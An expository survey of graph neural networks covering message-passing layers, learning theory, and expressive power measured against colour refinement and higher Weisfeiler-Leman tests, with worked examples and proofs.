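# What graph neural networks can represent and what they can be shown to learn

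## Graph neural networks, and what it means to learn a function from examples

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes, such as atoms and the bonds between them or people and their friendships. The model gives every node a state, repeatedly updates that state by combining it with the states of the node's neighbours, and then makes a prediction for each node or one for the whole graph. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) lists drug design, weather forecasting and combinatorial optimisation among the uses. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) fits more than 200 graph neural network designs into one equation and adds recommendation and social-network analysis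 to the list.

Graph neural networks had an early success in chemistry. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) used a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules to train and test networks that predict 13 properties of each molecule. Chemists compute these properties with a quantum-mechanical simulation that takes around an hour for one of the larger molecules in the collection. The trained networks were about 300,000 times faster, and for 11 of the 13 properties their predictions matched the simulation's results to within chemists' target error.

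We can ask whether any setting of such a model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, makes it compute the function we want, and whether training on examples finds such a setting. We need some vocabulary about graphs and networks for the first question, and some about learning for the second.

### Graphs and the numbering of their nodes

A graph $G=(V,E)$ consists of a finite set $V$ of nodes and a set $E$ of edges. The neighbours of a node $v$ form the set $N(v)$, whose size is the degree of $v$. Each node also has a feature, a vector of numbers $x_v$ that describes it. If the node represents an atom, this vector might encode the chemical element.

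Two graphs are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their nodes preserves both edges and features. They are then the same graph with different names on the nodes. A computer, however, has to store the nodes in some order. It usually keeps an adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere, and a matrix $X$ with one row of features per node. Renumbering the nodes shuffles these matrices and leaves the graph as it was. A function $F$ is permutation invariant if it ignores the shuffling:

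$$F(PAP^{\top},PX)=F(A,X)\quad\text{for every permutation matrix }P.$$

Predictions for single nodes have to satisfy a matching condition, equivariance: after a renumbering, each node keeps the prediction it had.

An ordinary feed-forward network takes a vector of fixed length as input and alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. Kostylev's *Foundations of Graph Neural Networks (A Logician’s View)* describes three problems with giving such a network a graph. For a 250-by-250 grid with one number per node and 500 units in the next layer, the first step alone needs 31,250,000 weights. Renumbering the nodes may change the output. The network also cannot accept a graph with even one more node.

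### The message-passing layer

A message-passing network avoids these troubles by applying the same small functions at every node. Gilmer and colleagues introduced the general form as a common description of at least eight earlier models. Every node starts from its feature, $h_v^{(0)}=x_v$, and layer $t$ computes

$$m_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{AGG}^{(t)}\big(\{\!\{h_u^{(t-1)}:u\in N(v)\}\!\}\big),\qquad h_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{UPD}^{(t)}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},m_v^{(t)}\big).$$

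The double braces denote a multiset, a collection without order in which repeated elements count. AGG, the aggregation, condenses the neighbours' states into one vector, and UPD, the update, merges that vector with the node's own state. If the task calls for one answer per graph, a readout condenses the final states after $L$ layers,

$$h_G=\mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{\!\{h_v^{(L)}:v\in V\}\!\}\big),$$

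and a small feed-forward network usually turns $h_G$ into the prediction. Since aggregation and readout act on multisets, the numbering of the nodes cannot affect the result. Since all nodes share the same functions, the number of weights does not grow with the graph.

The three common aggregations are the sum, the mean and the maximum of the neighbours' states, taken coordinate by coordinate. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes the Graph Isomorphism Network as using the sum, the Graph Convolutional Network as using the mean over the neighbours and the node itself, and one variant of GraphSAGE as using the maximum. The original convolutional network uses a slightly different average, with weights that depend on the degrees of both nodes. A typical update is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h_v+W_2m_v+b)$, where the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $b$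 are learned in training.

In the path $a$–$b$–$c$, $b$ has two neighbours and the end nodes have one each. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ have features 3, 1 and 1, the aggregation is the sum, and the update is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_v+m_v-3)$.

| Node | Old state | Neighbours' states | Sum | Old state + sum − 3 | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
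| $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A readout that adds the new states gives 3. The choice of aggregation matters only at $b$, the only node with more than one neighbour. The mean of its neighbours' states is 2, which would make the new state of $b$ 0 and the readout 1. The maximum is 3, which would make the new state 1 and the readout 2.

The example also shows that information travels one step per layer. If the feature of $a$ rises from 3 to 5, the first layer changes the states of $a$ and $b$ but leaves $c$ at 0. The change reaches $c$ only in the second layer. In general, a node's state after $t$ layers depends only on the part of the graph within $t$ steps of it.

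The coefficients 1, 1 and −3 in the update were one choice of weights. If the weights are left open, we have an architecture, which defines a set of functions, one for each choice of weights. Kostylev points out that people use "a graph neural network" to mean either the architecture or the network with particular weights, and the ambiguity matters here. An architecture can represent a function if some choice of weights computes it exactly. It can approximate the function if, for every allowed error, however small, some choice of weights comes that close. It can distinguish two graphs if some choice of weights gives them different outputs. All three abilities are part of the architecture's expressive power, and none of them involves examples.

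### Learning from examples

Learning starts from a training set of $m$ pairs $(G_i,y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the label that the target, the unknown function one wants to recover, assigns to the graph $G_i$. A loss $\ell$ scores each prediction, for instance by its squared distance from the label. The training error of a function $f$ is its average loss on the training set,

$$\hat R(f)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(G_i),y_i\big),$$

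and what one actually cares about is the expected loss $R(f)$, the average over the whole distribution from which the graphs come. Nobody can compute $R(f)$ without knowing that distribution. In practice one estimates it by the test error, the average loss on examples held back from training. (For predictions about nodes, even the distribution takes some choosing. Vasileiou and colleagues describe one framework that draws a new graph along with each node, and another that fixes a single graph and draws only nodes.)

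Training usually means gradient descent. With $w$ for the list of all weights, the procedure starts somewhere and repeats

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial \hat R}{\partial w},$$

a step of size $\eta$ in the direction in which the training error falls fastest. Stochastic gradient descent saves work by computing each step from one randomly chosen example, or a few.

A function can have low training error and still do badly on new graphs. For example, a function that stores the training graphs with their labels and answers 0 on every other graph has zero training error. If half of all graphs have label 1, and no single graph turns up with noticeable probability, this function is wrong about half the time on new graphs. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses a similar example, about the taste of papayas, to show why a learner must be restricted in advance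 to some set of functions, as it is when we choose an architecture.

The standard definition of successful learning goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). In its modern form, for yes-or-no labels, a set of functions $\mathcal F$ is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a number $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ with the following property. For every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, every distribution over inputs and every target function in $\mathcal F$, given at least $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ independent examples, the algorithm returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a function that errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. "Approximately" refers to the error $\varepsilon$, and "probably" refers to $\delta$, which allows for an unlucky sample. The smallest $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ that works is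 the sample complexity.

For a finite set of functions the count is simple. According to *Understanding Machine Learning*, any algorithm that returns a function in $\mathcal F$ with zero training error succeeds once

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

An architecture with 100 weights of 16 bits each defines at most $2^{1600}$ functions, so for $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$ about 111,000 examples are enough. For infinite sets of functions, the VC dimension replaces the count as the measure of size.

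The definition is strict because the guarantee must hold for every distribution, so a proof that some set is not learnable may rest on distributions that never occur in practice. The definition is otherwise lenient. The learned function may make a small share of errors, and it is tested only on the distribution that supplied the examples, so a network trained on molecules of up to nine heavy atoms has no guarantee for a protein.

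The target may also lie outside $\mathcal F$. The agnostic version of the definition then requires the learned function's error to be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error achievable in the set, $R(f)\le\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}R(f')+\varepsilon$. If that minimum is large, a function can meet this requirement and still have large error.

Valiant also required the algorithm to finish in polynomial time, a condition that many later statements omit. This condition changes which functions are learnable. Valiant observed that if good cryptographic functions exist, some functions are easy to compute but no efficient algorithm can learn them, because learning them would amount to breaking the code.

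### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, put the pieces into one equation. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor of any kind, $f_{\mathcal F}$ the function in $\mathcal F$ with the lowest expected loss, $\hat f$ the one with the lowest training error, and $\tilde f$ the function that training actually returns. Then

$$R(\tilde f)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F})-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f)-R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

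The identity holds because the middle terms cancel (Bottou and Bousquet average it over training sets). It is useful because it separates three failures that look alike from outside. To see this in a toy problem, let the target be the number of nodes in a connected graph with at least two nodes, and let every feature be 1.

Suppose first that both the aggregation and the readout take means. The mean of any number of ones is 1, so all nodes in all such graphs end in the same state and the output never varies. No choice of weights makes this network count. The resulting error is called approximation error, and more data or longer training cannot reduce it.

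Now switch to sums, with one layer and a constant $c$ added at the end:

$$F(G)=c+\sum_{v\in V}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1h_v+w_2m_v+b).$$

Setting $w_1=1$ and the other weights to 0 gives the number of nodes, so the approximation error is zero. Setting $w_2=\tfrac12$, $c=1$ and the other weights to 0 gives the number of edges plus one, because each edge contributes to the degree of two nodes. The two numbers are equal on any connected graph without cycles. If one graph in fifty contains a cycle, a training set of 20 graphs has about a two in three chance of containing no such graph, in which case both rules fit the training set exactly. The loss from picking the wrong rule is estimation error. With 200 graphs, the chance that none contains a cycle is less than 2%.

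Suppose finally that there are enough training graphs and gradient descent starts from $w_1=w_2=-1$ and $b=c=0$. The input to every ReLU is negative, so each output is 0 and stays 0 under any small change in $w_1$, $w_2$ or $b$. The gradients for these three parameters are therefore 0, and only $c$ changes. With squared loss, $c$ settles at the average number of nodes in the training graphs, which the network predicts for every graph. This is optimisation error, because weights that fit perfectly exist and the training data determine them, but training from this start does not reach them. A different start might well avoid it, which is one reason guarantees about training tend to include conditions on the initial parameters.

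The three parts trade off against each other. A larger set of functions lowers the approximation error but typically raises the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but take more computing time, and stopping the optimisation early saves time but loses some accuracy. Bottou and Bousquet also derive how fast gradient descent converges, but only for models that are linear in their weights, with a convex loss that has a single minimum. Neither condition holds for message-passing networks in general, so those rates do not apply to them.

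Many theorems about learning avoid the third part. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that analyses which start from a set of functions often assume that training error is minimised exactly. This assumption makes the optimisation error zero. The resulting bound applies to $\hat f$, and to a trained network only if training finds $\hat f$ or a function about as good.

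The theory of graph neural networks began with expressive power, which affects only the approximation term. Xu and colleagues studied it in 2018 because, they said, designers were relying on intuition and trial and error, with little idea of what their networks could not do. Researchers could also compare these networks with colour refinement, a procedure from the 1960s for telling graphs apart, because it updates each node from its neighbours in almost the same way as a message-passing layer. The other two terms received much less work. The position paper *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* (2024) called generalisation and optimisation "severely understudied", and in August 2026 Navuluru and colleagues still listed a theory that joins them to expressive power as an open problem.

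## Which graphs a message-passing network can tell apart

Xu and colleagues point out that a network that always gave non-isomorphic graphs different outputs would solve the graph isomorphism problem, which is hard. They therefore compare message-passing networks with colour refinement, a fast test that tells most non-isomorphic graphs apart, but not all. For any two graphs, some message-passing network can tell them apart if and only if colour refinement can.

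### Colour refinement

Colour refinement, or 1-WL (the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman procedure), starts by giving every node a colour that stands for its feature, so that nodes with equal features have equal colours. Each round then computes new colours for all nodes at once:

$$c_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{HASH}\big(c_v^{(t-1)},\{\!\{c_u^{(t-1)}:u\in N(v)\}\!\}\big).$$

HASH is injective, meaning different inputs produce different colours. Two nodes therefore get the same new colour only if they had the same old colour and the same number of neighbours of each colour.

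To compare two graphs, we run the procedure on both and count the nodes of each colour after every round. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If a round splits no group of equally coloured nodes, later rounds will not split one either, so the procedure stops. If the counts still match at that point, the graphs may or may not be isomorphic. Groups never merge, because HASH takes the old colour as part of its input, so graphs with $n$ nodes need at most $n$ rounds. Geerts, in *Graph Learning*, gives the running time as $O((|V|+|E|)\log|V|)$, little more than the time needed to read the graph.

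The carbon skeletons of 3-methylpentane and 2-methylpentane each have six atoms, one of which has three branches. The branches have lengths one, two and two in 3-methylpentane, and one, one and three in 2-methylpentane. All nodes start with the same colour. After the first round, a node has colour A, B or C if it has one, two or three neighbours, respectively. Both skeletons then have three nodes of colour A, two of colour B and one of colour C, so the first round does not separate them. The second round does, because the C node's neighbours are one A and two Bs in 3-methylpentane, but two As and one B in 2-methylpentane.

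| Own colour | Neighbours' colours | Nodes in 3-methylpentane | Nodes in 2-methylpentane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 2 | 1 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 0 |
| B | B, C | 0 | 1 |
| B | A, B | 0 | 1 |
| C | A, B, B | 1 | 0 |
| C | A, A, B | 0 | 1 |

In both a six-node cycle and a pair of separate triangles, every node starts with the same colour and has two neighbours of that colour. The first round therefore gives no node a different colour from the others, and the procedure stops with six nodes of one colour in each graph, even though only the cycle is connected.

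The same thing happens with any two graphs of equal size whose nodes all have the same degree and the same feature. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) gives the example of decaprismane and dodecahedrane, which both have the formula C₂₀H₂₀ and whose carbon atoms each bond to three others. Colour refinement can also fail when the nodes differ in degree. It cannot distinguish decalin, two six-membered rings that share a bond, from bicyclopentyl, two five-membered rings with a bond between them.

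Colour refinement rarely fails to tell non-isomorphic graphs apart. It separates any two non-isomorphic trees, and the probability that it fails on two graphs drawn uniformly at random goes to zero as the graphs grow. According to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023), it also separates most graphs in the common benchmark collections.

### Why no network separates more

Xu and colleagues and, independently, Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (*Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, 2018) proved that a message-passing network cannot tell apart two graphs that colour refinement cannot. They showed that two nodes with the same colour after $t$ rounds, whether in the same graph or in different ones, have the same state after $t$ layers, whatever the weights.

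For $t=0$ this holds because both the colours and the states come from the features. Suppose it holds for $t$, and let $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after round $t+1$. Since HASH is injective, $u$ and $v$ had the same colour after round $t$, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By assumption, equal colours mean equal states at layer $t$, so $u$ and $v$ have the same state there and their neighbours have the same multiset of states. AGG and UPD then receive the same inputs for both nodes, so $u$ and $v$ have the same state at layer $t+1$.

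If colour refinement has not separated two graphs after $L$ rounds, both have the same number of nodes of each colour. They therefore have the same multiset of node states after $L$ layers, and the readout gives them the same output.

The argument assumes only that AGG, UPD and the readout are functions of their inputs, so wider states, a different nonlinearity or longer training do not change the limit. Sato notes that the argument also covers networks whose aggregation uses degrees or learned attention weights, since the messages can carry that information. If the six-node cycle and the two triangles have different labels, every message-passing network without extra features misclassifies at least one of them.

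### Sum, mean and maximum

A network can distinguish less than colour refinement only if AGG, UPD or the readout maps different inputs to the same result. If all three are injective, a converse induction shows that nodes with different colours get different states, and graphs with different colour counts get different outputs. Xu and colleagues proved that such a network, with enough layers, separates every pair of graphs that colour refinement separates. It remains to determine which aggregations are injective on multisets.

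| Two multisets | Sums | Means | Maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 1} and {1, 1, 1} | 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| {1, 2} and {1, 1, 2} | 3 and 4 | 1.5 and 1.33 | 2 and 2 |
| {1, 2} and {1, 1, 2, 2} | 3 and 6 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {2, 3} | 5 and 5 | 1 and 2.5 | 1 and 3 |

The last row shows that the plain sum is not injective either, but transforming each element before summing can make it injective. Replacing every $x$ by $10^{-x}$ changes the two sums in the last row to 0.5 and 0.011. As long as a multiset has at most nine elements, the digit in the $x$-th decimal place of the sum is the number of copies of $x$, so the sum determines the multiset. Larger multisets need a base larger than 10.

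No such repair exists for the mean or the maximum. In the first row, any transformation $f$ turns both multisets into copies of $f(1)$, so their mean and maximum are both $f(1)$ however many copies there are. Xu and colleagues showed that, with a suitable transformation, the mean determines the proportions of the elements and nothing more, while the maximum determines only which elements occur. If features rarely repeat among a node's neighbours, the mean loses little information.

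The transformation has to be nonlinear on the values that occur. A single ReLU layer without a constant term maps each positive $x$ to $wx$ if $w$ is positive and to 0 otherwise, so the two multisets in the last row of the table both sum to $5w$ or both to 0. Adding a constant term can separate them, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ gives sums of 0 and 3. Xu and colleagues still chose feed-forward networks with more than one layer (MLPs), because single layers cannot approximate every function of a multiset.

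Their Graph Isomorphism Network updates states by

$$h_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(t)})\,h_v^{(t-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

The number $\epsilon$ distinguishes a node's own state from its neighbours' states. With $\epsilon=0$, a node in state 1 whose only neighbour is in state 2 gets the same total as a node in state 2 whose only neighbour is in state 1. An irrational $\epsilon$ prevents this if the transformed states are rational numbers, as they are under the decimal encoding. If two nodes with different transformed states $a$ and $a'$ had equal totals, the irrational number $\epsilon(a-a')$ would equal a difference of sums of rational numbers, which is rational. If the two nodes have the same state, equal totals mean equal sums over the neighbours, and therefore equal multisets.

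Xu and colleagues also trained these variants. Two of their datasets contain Reddit discussion threads in which every node has the same feature, so averaging over neighbours yields no information. Networks using the mean reached 50.0% test accuracy on the two-class dataset and 20.0% on the five-class one, both chance level. The Graph Isomorphism Network with $\epsilon=0$ reached 92.4% and 57.5%. On a dataset of proteins, whose nodes have informative features, the test accuracies of sum and mean differed by less than one percentage point.

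Another result from Reddit is harder to explain by expressive power. If the nodes have their degrees as features, a network can in principle recover the sum from the mean by multiplying by the degree, but the mean reached only 71.2% and 41.3% accuracy with these features.

The injectivity results assume that the possible features form a countable set, such as the chemical elements. For arbitrary real-valued features, *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) cites a later result that injective aggregation requires as many aggregators as the node has neighbours.

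### How large a matching network must be

Morris and colleagues built a matching network from the simplest kind of layer, a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity. They give nodes of different colours linearly independent state vectors, so the sum of the neighbours' states determines how many neighbours have each colour. But $n$ nodes may have $n$ different colours, and $n$ linearly independent vectors need $n$ dimensions, so a graph with 1,000 nodes may need states of length 1,000. The weights also depend on the graph.

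Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas (2024), in *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs*, observed that this requirement is stronger than necessary. The coefficients in the sum are whole numbers, because they count neighbours, so the features only need to be linearly independent over the rationals. Single real numbers can satisfy this condition. If three colours correspond to $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt5$, then a sum of $2\sqrt2+\sqrt5$ can only come from two neighbours of the first colour and one of the third. This independence must be restored after each layer. Bravo and colleagues proved that a non-polynomial analytic nonlinearity, such as the sigmoid $e^x/(1+e^x)$, does so for all but countably many values of a scaling factor $\gamma$.

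For graphs without features, this gives a network with one number per node and one parameter,

$$h_v^{(t)}=\sigma\Big(\gamma h_v^{(t-1)}+\gamma\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(t-1)}\Big),\qquad h_v^{(0)}=1,$$

that matches colour refinement on graphs of every size, provided that the arithmetic is precise enough. Bravo and colleagues drew 50 random values of $\gamma$ and tested them on two collections of 300 random graphs with 50 to 250 nodes. In each collection at least 44 of the 50 values reproduced colour refinement on all 300 graphs. The number of bits needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of nodes, in tests with up to 3,000 nodes. So the cost has moved from the width of the states to their precision.

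The number of features per node that a network needs to match colour refinement depends on its nonlinearity. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) had already proved that one is enough with analytic nonlinearities and random weights. In its test on 600 graphs from a standard collection, three analytic nonlinearities matched colour refinement with a single feature. Three piecewise-linear ones, a family that includes ReLU, sometimes failed to match it when there were few features.

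### Ways past the limit, and their price

To separate the six-node cycle from the two triangles, one has to change the procedure or its input. The most systematic change is to colour tuples of nodes instead of single nodes. In the $k$-dimensional procedure, $k$-WL, the starting colour of a tuple $s=(s_1,\dots,s_k)$ records the features of its nodes, which of them are equal and which are adjacent. Each round then replaces one entry at a time by every node of the graph:

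$$c^{(t)}(s)=\mathrm{HASH}\big(c^{(t-1)}(s),M_1(s),\dots,M_k(s)\big),\qquad M_j(s)=\{\!\{c^{(t-1)}(s_1,\dots,s_{j-1},w,s_{j+1},\dots,s_k):w\in V\}\!\}.$$

With $k=3$ the starting colours already separate our pair, because only the triangles contain three mutually adjacent nodes. 2-WL separates the same pairs as 1-WL, but each further increase in $k$ separates strictly more. (Some papers use the "folklore" variant, whose level $k$ separates the same pairs as level $k+1$ here for $k\ge2$.) For every $k$ there are still non-isomorphic graphs, with a number of nodes proportional to $k$, that $k$-WL does not separate.

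Storing a state for every ordered triple of nodes takes a lot of memory, since a graph with 1,000 nodes has a billion of them. Morris and colleagues built networks on unordered sets of $k$ nodes, which reduces the count to about 166 million for $k = 3$ but loses some power. Sato describes a network that matches 3-WL by multiplying matrices of states, and it needs only one state per pair of nodes, or a million in this example. *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (Morris and Rattan, 2019) uses only a subset of each tuple's neighbours. This greatly reduces computation time, and one variant distinguishes more graphs than the original.

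Counting small subgraphs beforehand and adding the counts to the node features takes less computation. *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes a version in which each node receives, for every connected graph on at most $k$ nodes, the number of copies that contain it. With $k=3$, the counts separate the cycle from the two triangles, because no node of the cycle lies in a triangle. If degrees are small, the counting takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. But someone has to choose the patterns in advance, and the list grows quickly, from 2 connected graphs on three nodes to 21 on five and 853 on seven. Patterns of up to three nodes also do not separate an eight-node cycle from two four-node cycles, because the only such patterns in either graph are paths, and every node lies on the same number of paths of each length.

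Node identifiers break the symmetry completely. If every node has its own number as a feature, a network can detect that two neighbours of node 1 are adjacent to each other. The price is permutation invariance, because renumbering the nodes may now change the output. One can restore the invariance by averaging the output over all numberings, but a graph with 15 nodes already has about 1.3 trillion of them. Random features avoid a fixed numbering but make the output random. Papp and Wattenhofer warn that networks of either type may need unreasonably many training examples or generalise poorly. (A later section looks at what such networks learn in practice.)

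Node marking breaks the symmetry by giving only one node a distinct feature, say 1 for that node and 0 for all others. Suppose we mark one node in the six-node cycle and one in the two triangles. After one round of colour refinement, both graphs have the marked node, its two neighbours and three other nodes. The two neighbours are adjacent to each other in the triangle, but in the cycle each is adjacent to one of the three other nodes. The second round therefore gives them different colours in the two graphs, and the colour counts differ.

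Marking a node also distinguishes nodes within the same graph. All six nodes of the unmarked cycle have the same state in every layer. Once one is marked, colour refinement separates the nodes by their distance from it, into groups of 1, 2, 2 and 1.

If the task specifies a node, as a shortest-path problem does with its source, marking that node adds almost no computation and preserves permutation invariance, because the mark stays with the node when the nodes are renumbered. Otherwise, one can run the network once for each node, with that node marked, and combine the results as a multiset. For a graph with 1,000 nodes, this takes 1,000 runs, and marking each pair of nodes instead takes 499,500.

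Papp and Wattenhofer showed that such a collection of runs fails to separate two graphs exactly when their marked versions can be matched one to one so that colour refinement fails on every matched pair. According to *A Complete Expressiveness Hierarchy for Subgraph GNNs via Subgraph Weisfeiler-Lehman Tests* (2023), marking is the strongest of the common ways to derive one modified graph from each node. *From Relational Pooling to Subgraph GNNs* (2023) reports that networks with one such graph per node cannot separate any pair of graphs that 3-WL fails to separate. But with two marks at a time, a network can separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, two 16-node graphs on which 3-WL fails.

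### For each pair, some network

The upper limit and the result that matches it apply to weights in different ways. Let $F_w$ be the function that an architecture computes with weights $w$. The upper limit is a statement about all weights:

$$\text{for all }w\text{ and all pairs }(G,H)\text{ not separated by 1-WL:}\quad F_w(G)=F_w(H).$$

The converse, in its basic form, lets the weights depend on the pair, and sometimes the width and the number of layers too:

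$$\text{for every pair }(G,H)\text{ separated by 1-WL, there is a }w\text{ with}\quad F_w(G)\ne F_w(H).$$

A stronger statement would be that one $w$ works for all pairs. For example, if all features are 1, a one-layer network with sums can compute $|V|+w|E|$ for any $w\ge0$. For any two graphs that differ in their number of nodes or edges, some $w$ gives different outputs. But $w=1$ gives 9 both for a graph with four nodes and five edges and for one with five nodes and four edges. More generally, a fraction $w=p/q$ fails whenever one graph has $p$ more nodes and $q$ fewer edges than the other. An irrational $w$ would separate all such pairs, but ordinary floating-point weights are fractions.

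The results differ in how many graphs a single choice of weights works for. Finding one choice for a finite set of graphs is fairly easy, because one can treat all the graphs together as a single large graph. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) uses a construction for such sets. Sato restates the theorem on the Graph Isomorphism Network with explicit conditions, and stresses that the corresponding theorems for higher-dimensional networks give weights only for each pair of graphs separately.

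| Result | Graphs that one choice of weights serves | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | one given graph or pair | width grows with the number of nodes |
| *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* | a given finite set | sufficient width |
| Sato, on the Graph Isomorphism Network | all graphs of bounded degree, for a fixed number of rounds | finitely many possible features |
| Bravo and colleagues | graphs of every size | sufficient numerical precision |

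Even the stronger results establish only that suitable weights exist. The Graph Isomorphism Network architecture can match colour refinement, but with all weights set to zero it gives every graph the same output. The results also do not establish how far apart the outputs are. Under the decimal encoding, the codes for two multisets may differ only in the tenth decimal place, and Xu and colleagues left open how close together the learned states lie.

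A network that tells two graphs apart may still give the wrong outputs for them. In the experiments by Bravo and colleagues, most random values of $\gamma$ separated everything that colour refinement separates, with no training and no labels. Training has to make the outputs agree with the labels, including on graphs outside the training examples. *WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) says that "expressiveness results reveal little" about such graphs.

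## Which functions a message-passing network can compute

An architecture may distinguish every two graphs with different labels and still be unable to compute the labels on all graphs. Suppose the target is 1 for graphs with an odd number of nodes and 0 for all others, and every feature is 1. A sum readout gives the number of nodes $n$, so one simple network distinguishes any two graphs with different labels. If no graph has more than four nodes, a small feed-forward network after the readout can turn $n$ into the label:

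$$\mathrm{ReLU}(n)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-3).$$

This gives 1, 0, 1 and 0 for $n=1,2,3,4$, but −1 for $n=5$. One more ReLU term corrects the output for $n=5$, but the new formula fails at $n=6$.

No fixed ReLU network with sum aggregation computes the parity of the number of nodes $n$ to within less than ½ for every $n$. In a graph without edges, all nodes have the same state, which does not depend on $n$. The summed readout is therefore a fixed vector times $n$, so the output is a piecewise linear function of $n$ with finitely many pieces. After the last change of slope, the output follows a straight line, and no straight line stays within less than ½ of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ...

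Kostylev warns that papers use "expressive power" for several different claims. For a target $T$, the main ones are these:

| Claim | What has to exist |
|---|---|
| Distinguishing | for every two graphs with different labels, a network that gives them different outputs |
| Non-uniform approximation | for every size limit $N$ and error $\varepsilon$, a network within $\varepsilon$ of $T$ on all graphs with at most $N$ nodes |
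| Uniform approximation | for every error $\varepsilon$, one network within $\varepsilon$ of $T$ on graphs of every size |

Networks with sums and ReLUs satisfy the first two claims for the odd-or-even target, but not the uniform one.

### From distinguishing to approximating

On graphs of a fixed size, being able to distinguish graphs is almost enough to approximate functions on them. *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) considers graphs with $n$ nodes and finitely many possible features. It shows that if a collection of permutation-invariant functions contains, for every two non-isomorphic graphs, a function with different values on the two, then a feed-forward network that receives the values of enough of these functions can compute every invariant target exactly.

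The proof builds a detector for each graph $G$. For an input $X$, let

$$d_G(X)=\sum_{G'\not\cong G}\big|h_{G,G'}(X)-h_{G,G'}(G)\big|,$$

where $G'$ runs over all graphs on $n$ nodes that are not isomorphic to $G$. If $X$ is isomorphic to $G$, every term is 0. If not, $X$ is itself one of the graphs $G'$, and its own term is positive. A ReLU network can compute the absolute values, because $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. Let $\delta$ be the smallest positive value that $d_G$ takes. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-d_G(X)/\delta)$ is 1 if $X$ is isomorphic to $G$ and 0 otherwise, and

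$$T(X)=\sum_{G}T(G)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-d_G(X)/\delta_G\big),$$

with one $G$ from each class of isomorphic graphs.

Conversely, if a collection can approximate every invariant function, it can approximate the function that is 1 on $G$ and 0 on all graphs not isomorphic to $G$. An approximation with error 0.1 is enough to distinguish $G$ from those graphs.

The proof uses the fixed size to keep the sums finite and to ensure that $\delta$ is positive, which is certain only for a minimum over finitely many graphs. The construction is also very large, because each graph needs a detector and there are 12,005,168 different graphs on ten nodes even without features. In effect the network is a lookup table whose last weights are the values $T(G)$, so writing it down requires already knowing the target on every graph.

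If the features are real numbers from a closed and bounded range, there are infinitely many graphs of size $n$, so Chen and colleagues replace each detector with a function that responds to all graphs close to $G$. Finitely many of these functions cover all inputs. The result is then an approximation, and the target function must be continuous.

Message-passing networks cannot approximate every invariant function. For example, they cannot count triangles, because they give the same output for a six-node cycle and for two separate triangles. But the argument still works if we group together graphs that colour refinement cannot separate, instead of only isomorphic graphs. Azizian and Lelarge (2021) proved that message-passing networks can approximate every continuous function that has the same value for all graphs in each of these groups.

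D'Inverno, Bianchini and colleagues (2021), in *A New Perspective on the Approximation Capability of GNNs*, point out that that theorem excludes discontinuous target functions and, because it relies on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, does not give the size of the network. Their own construction allows discontinuous targets and needs only one number per node if the aggregation and update functions are general enough, but the network may be wrong on a set of inputs with small probability. Under any distribution over finite graphs, all graphs above some size together have small probability, so the network may be wrong on all of them.

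D'Inverno and colleagues also say that the number of layers needed is the graph's diameter (the largest distance between two nodes) plus one. This is not always enough. For example, joining one extra node to every node of a long path gives a graph of diameter 2, but colour refinement works inwards from the two ends of the path and needs about half as many rounds as the path has nodes.

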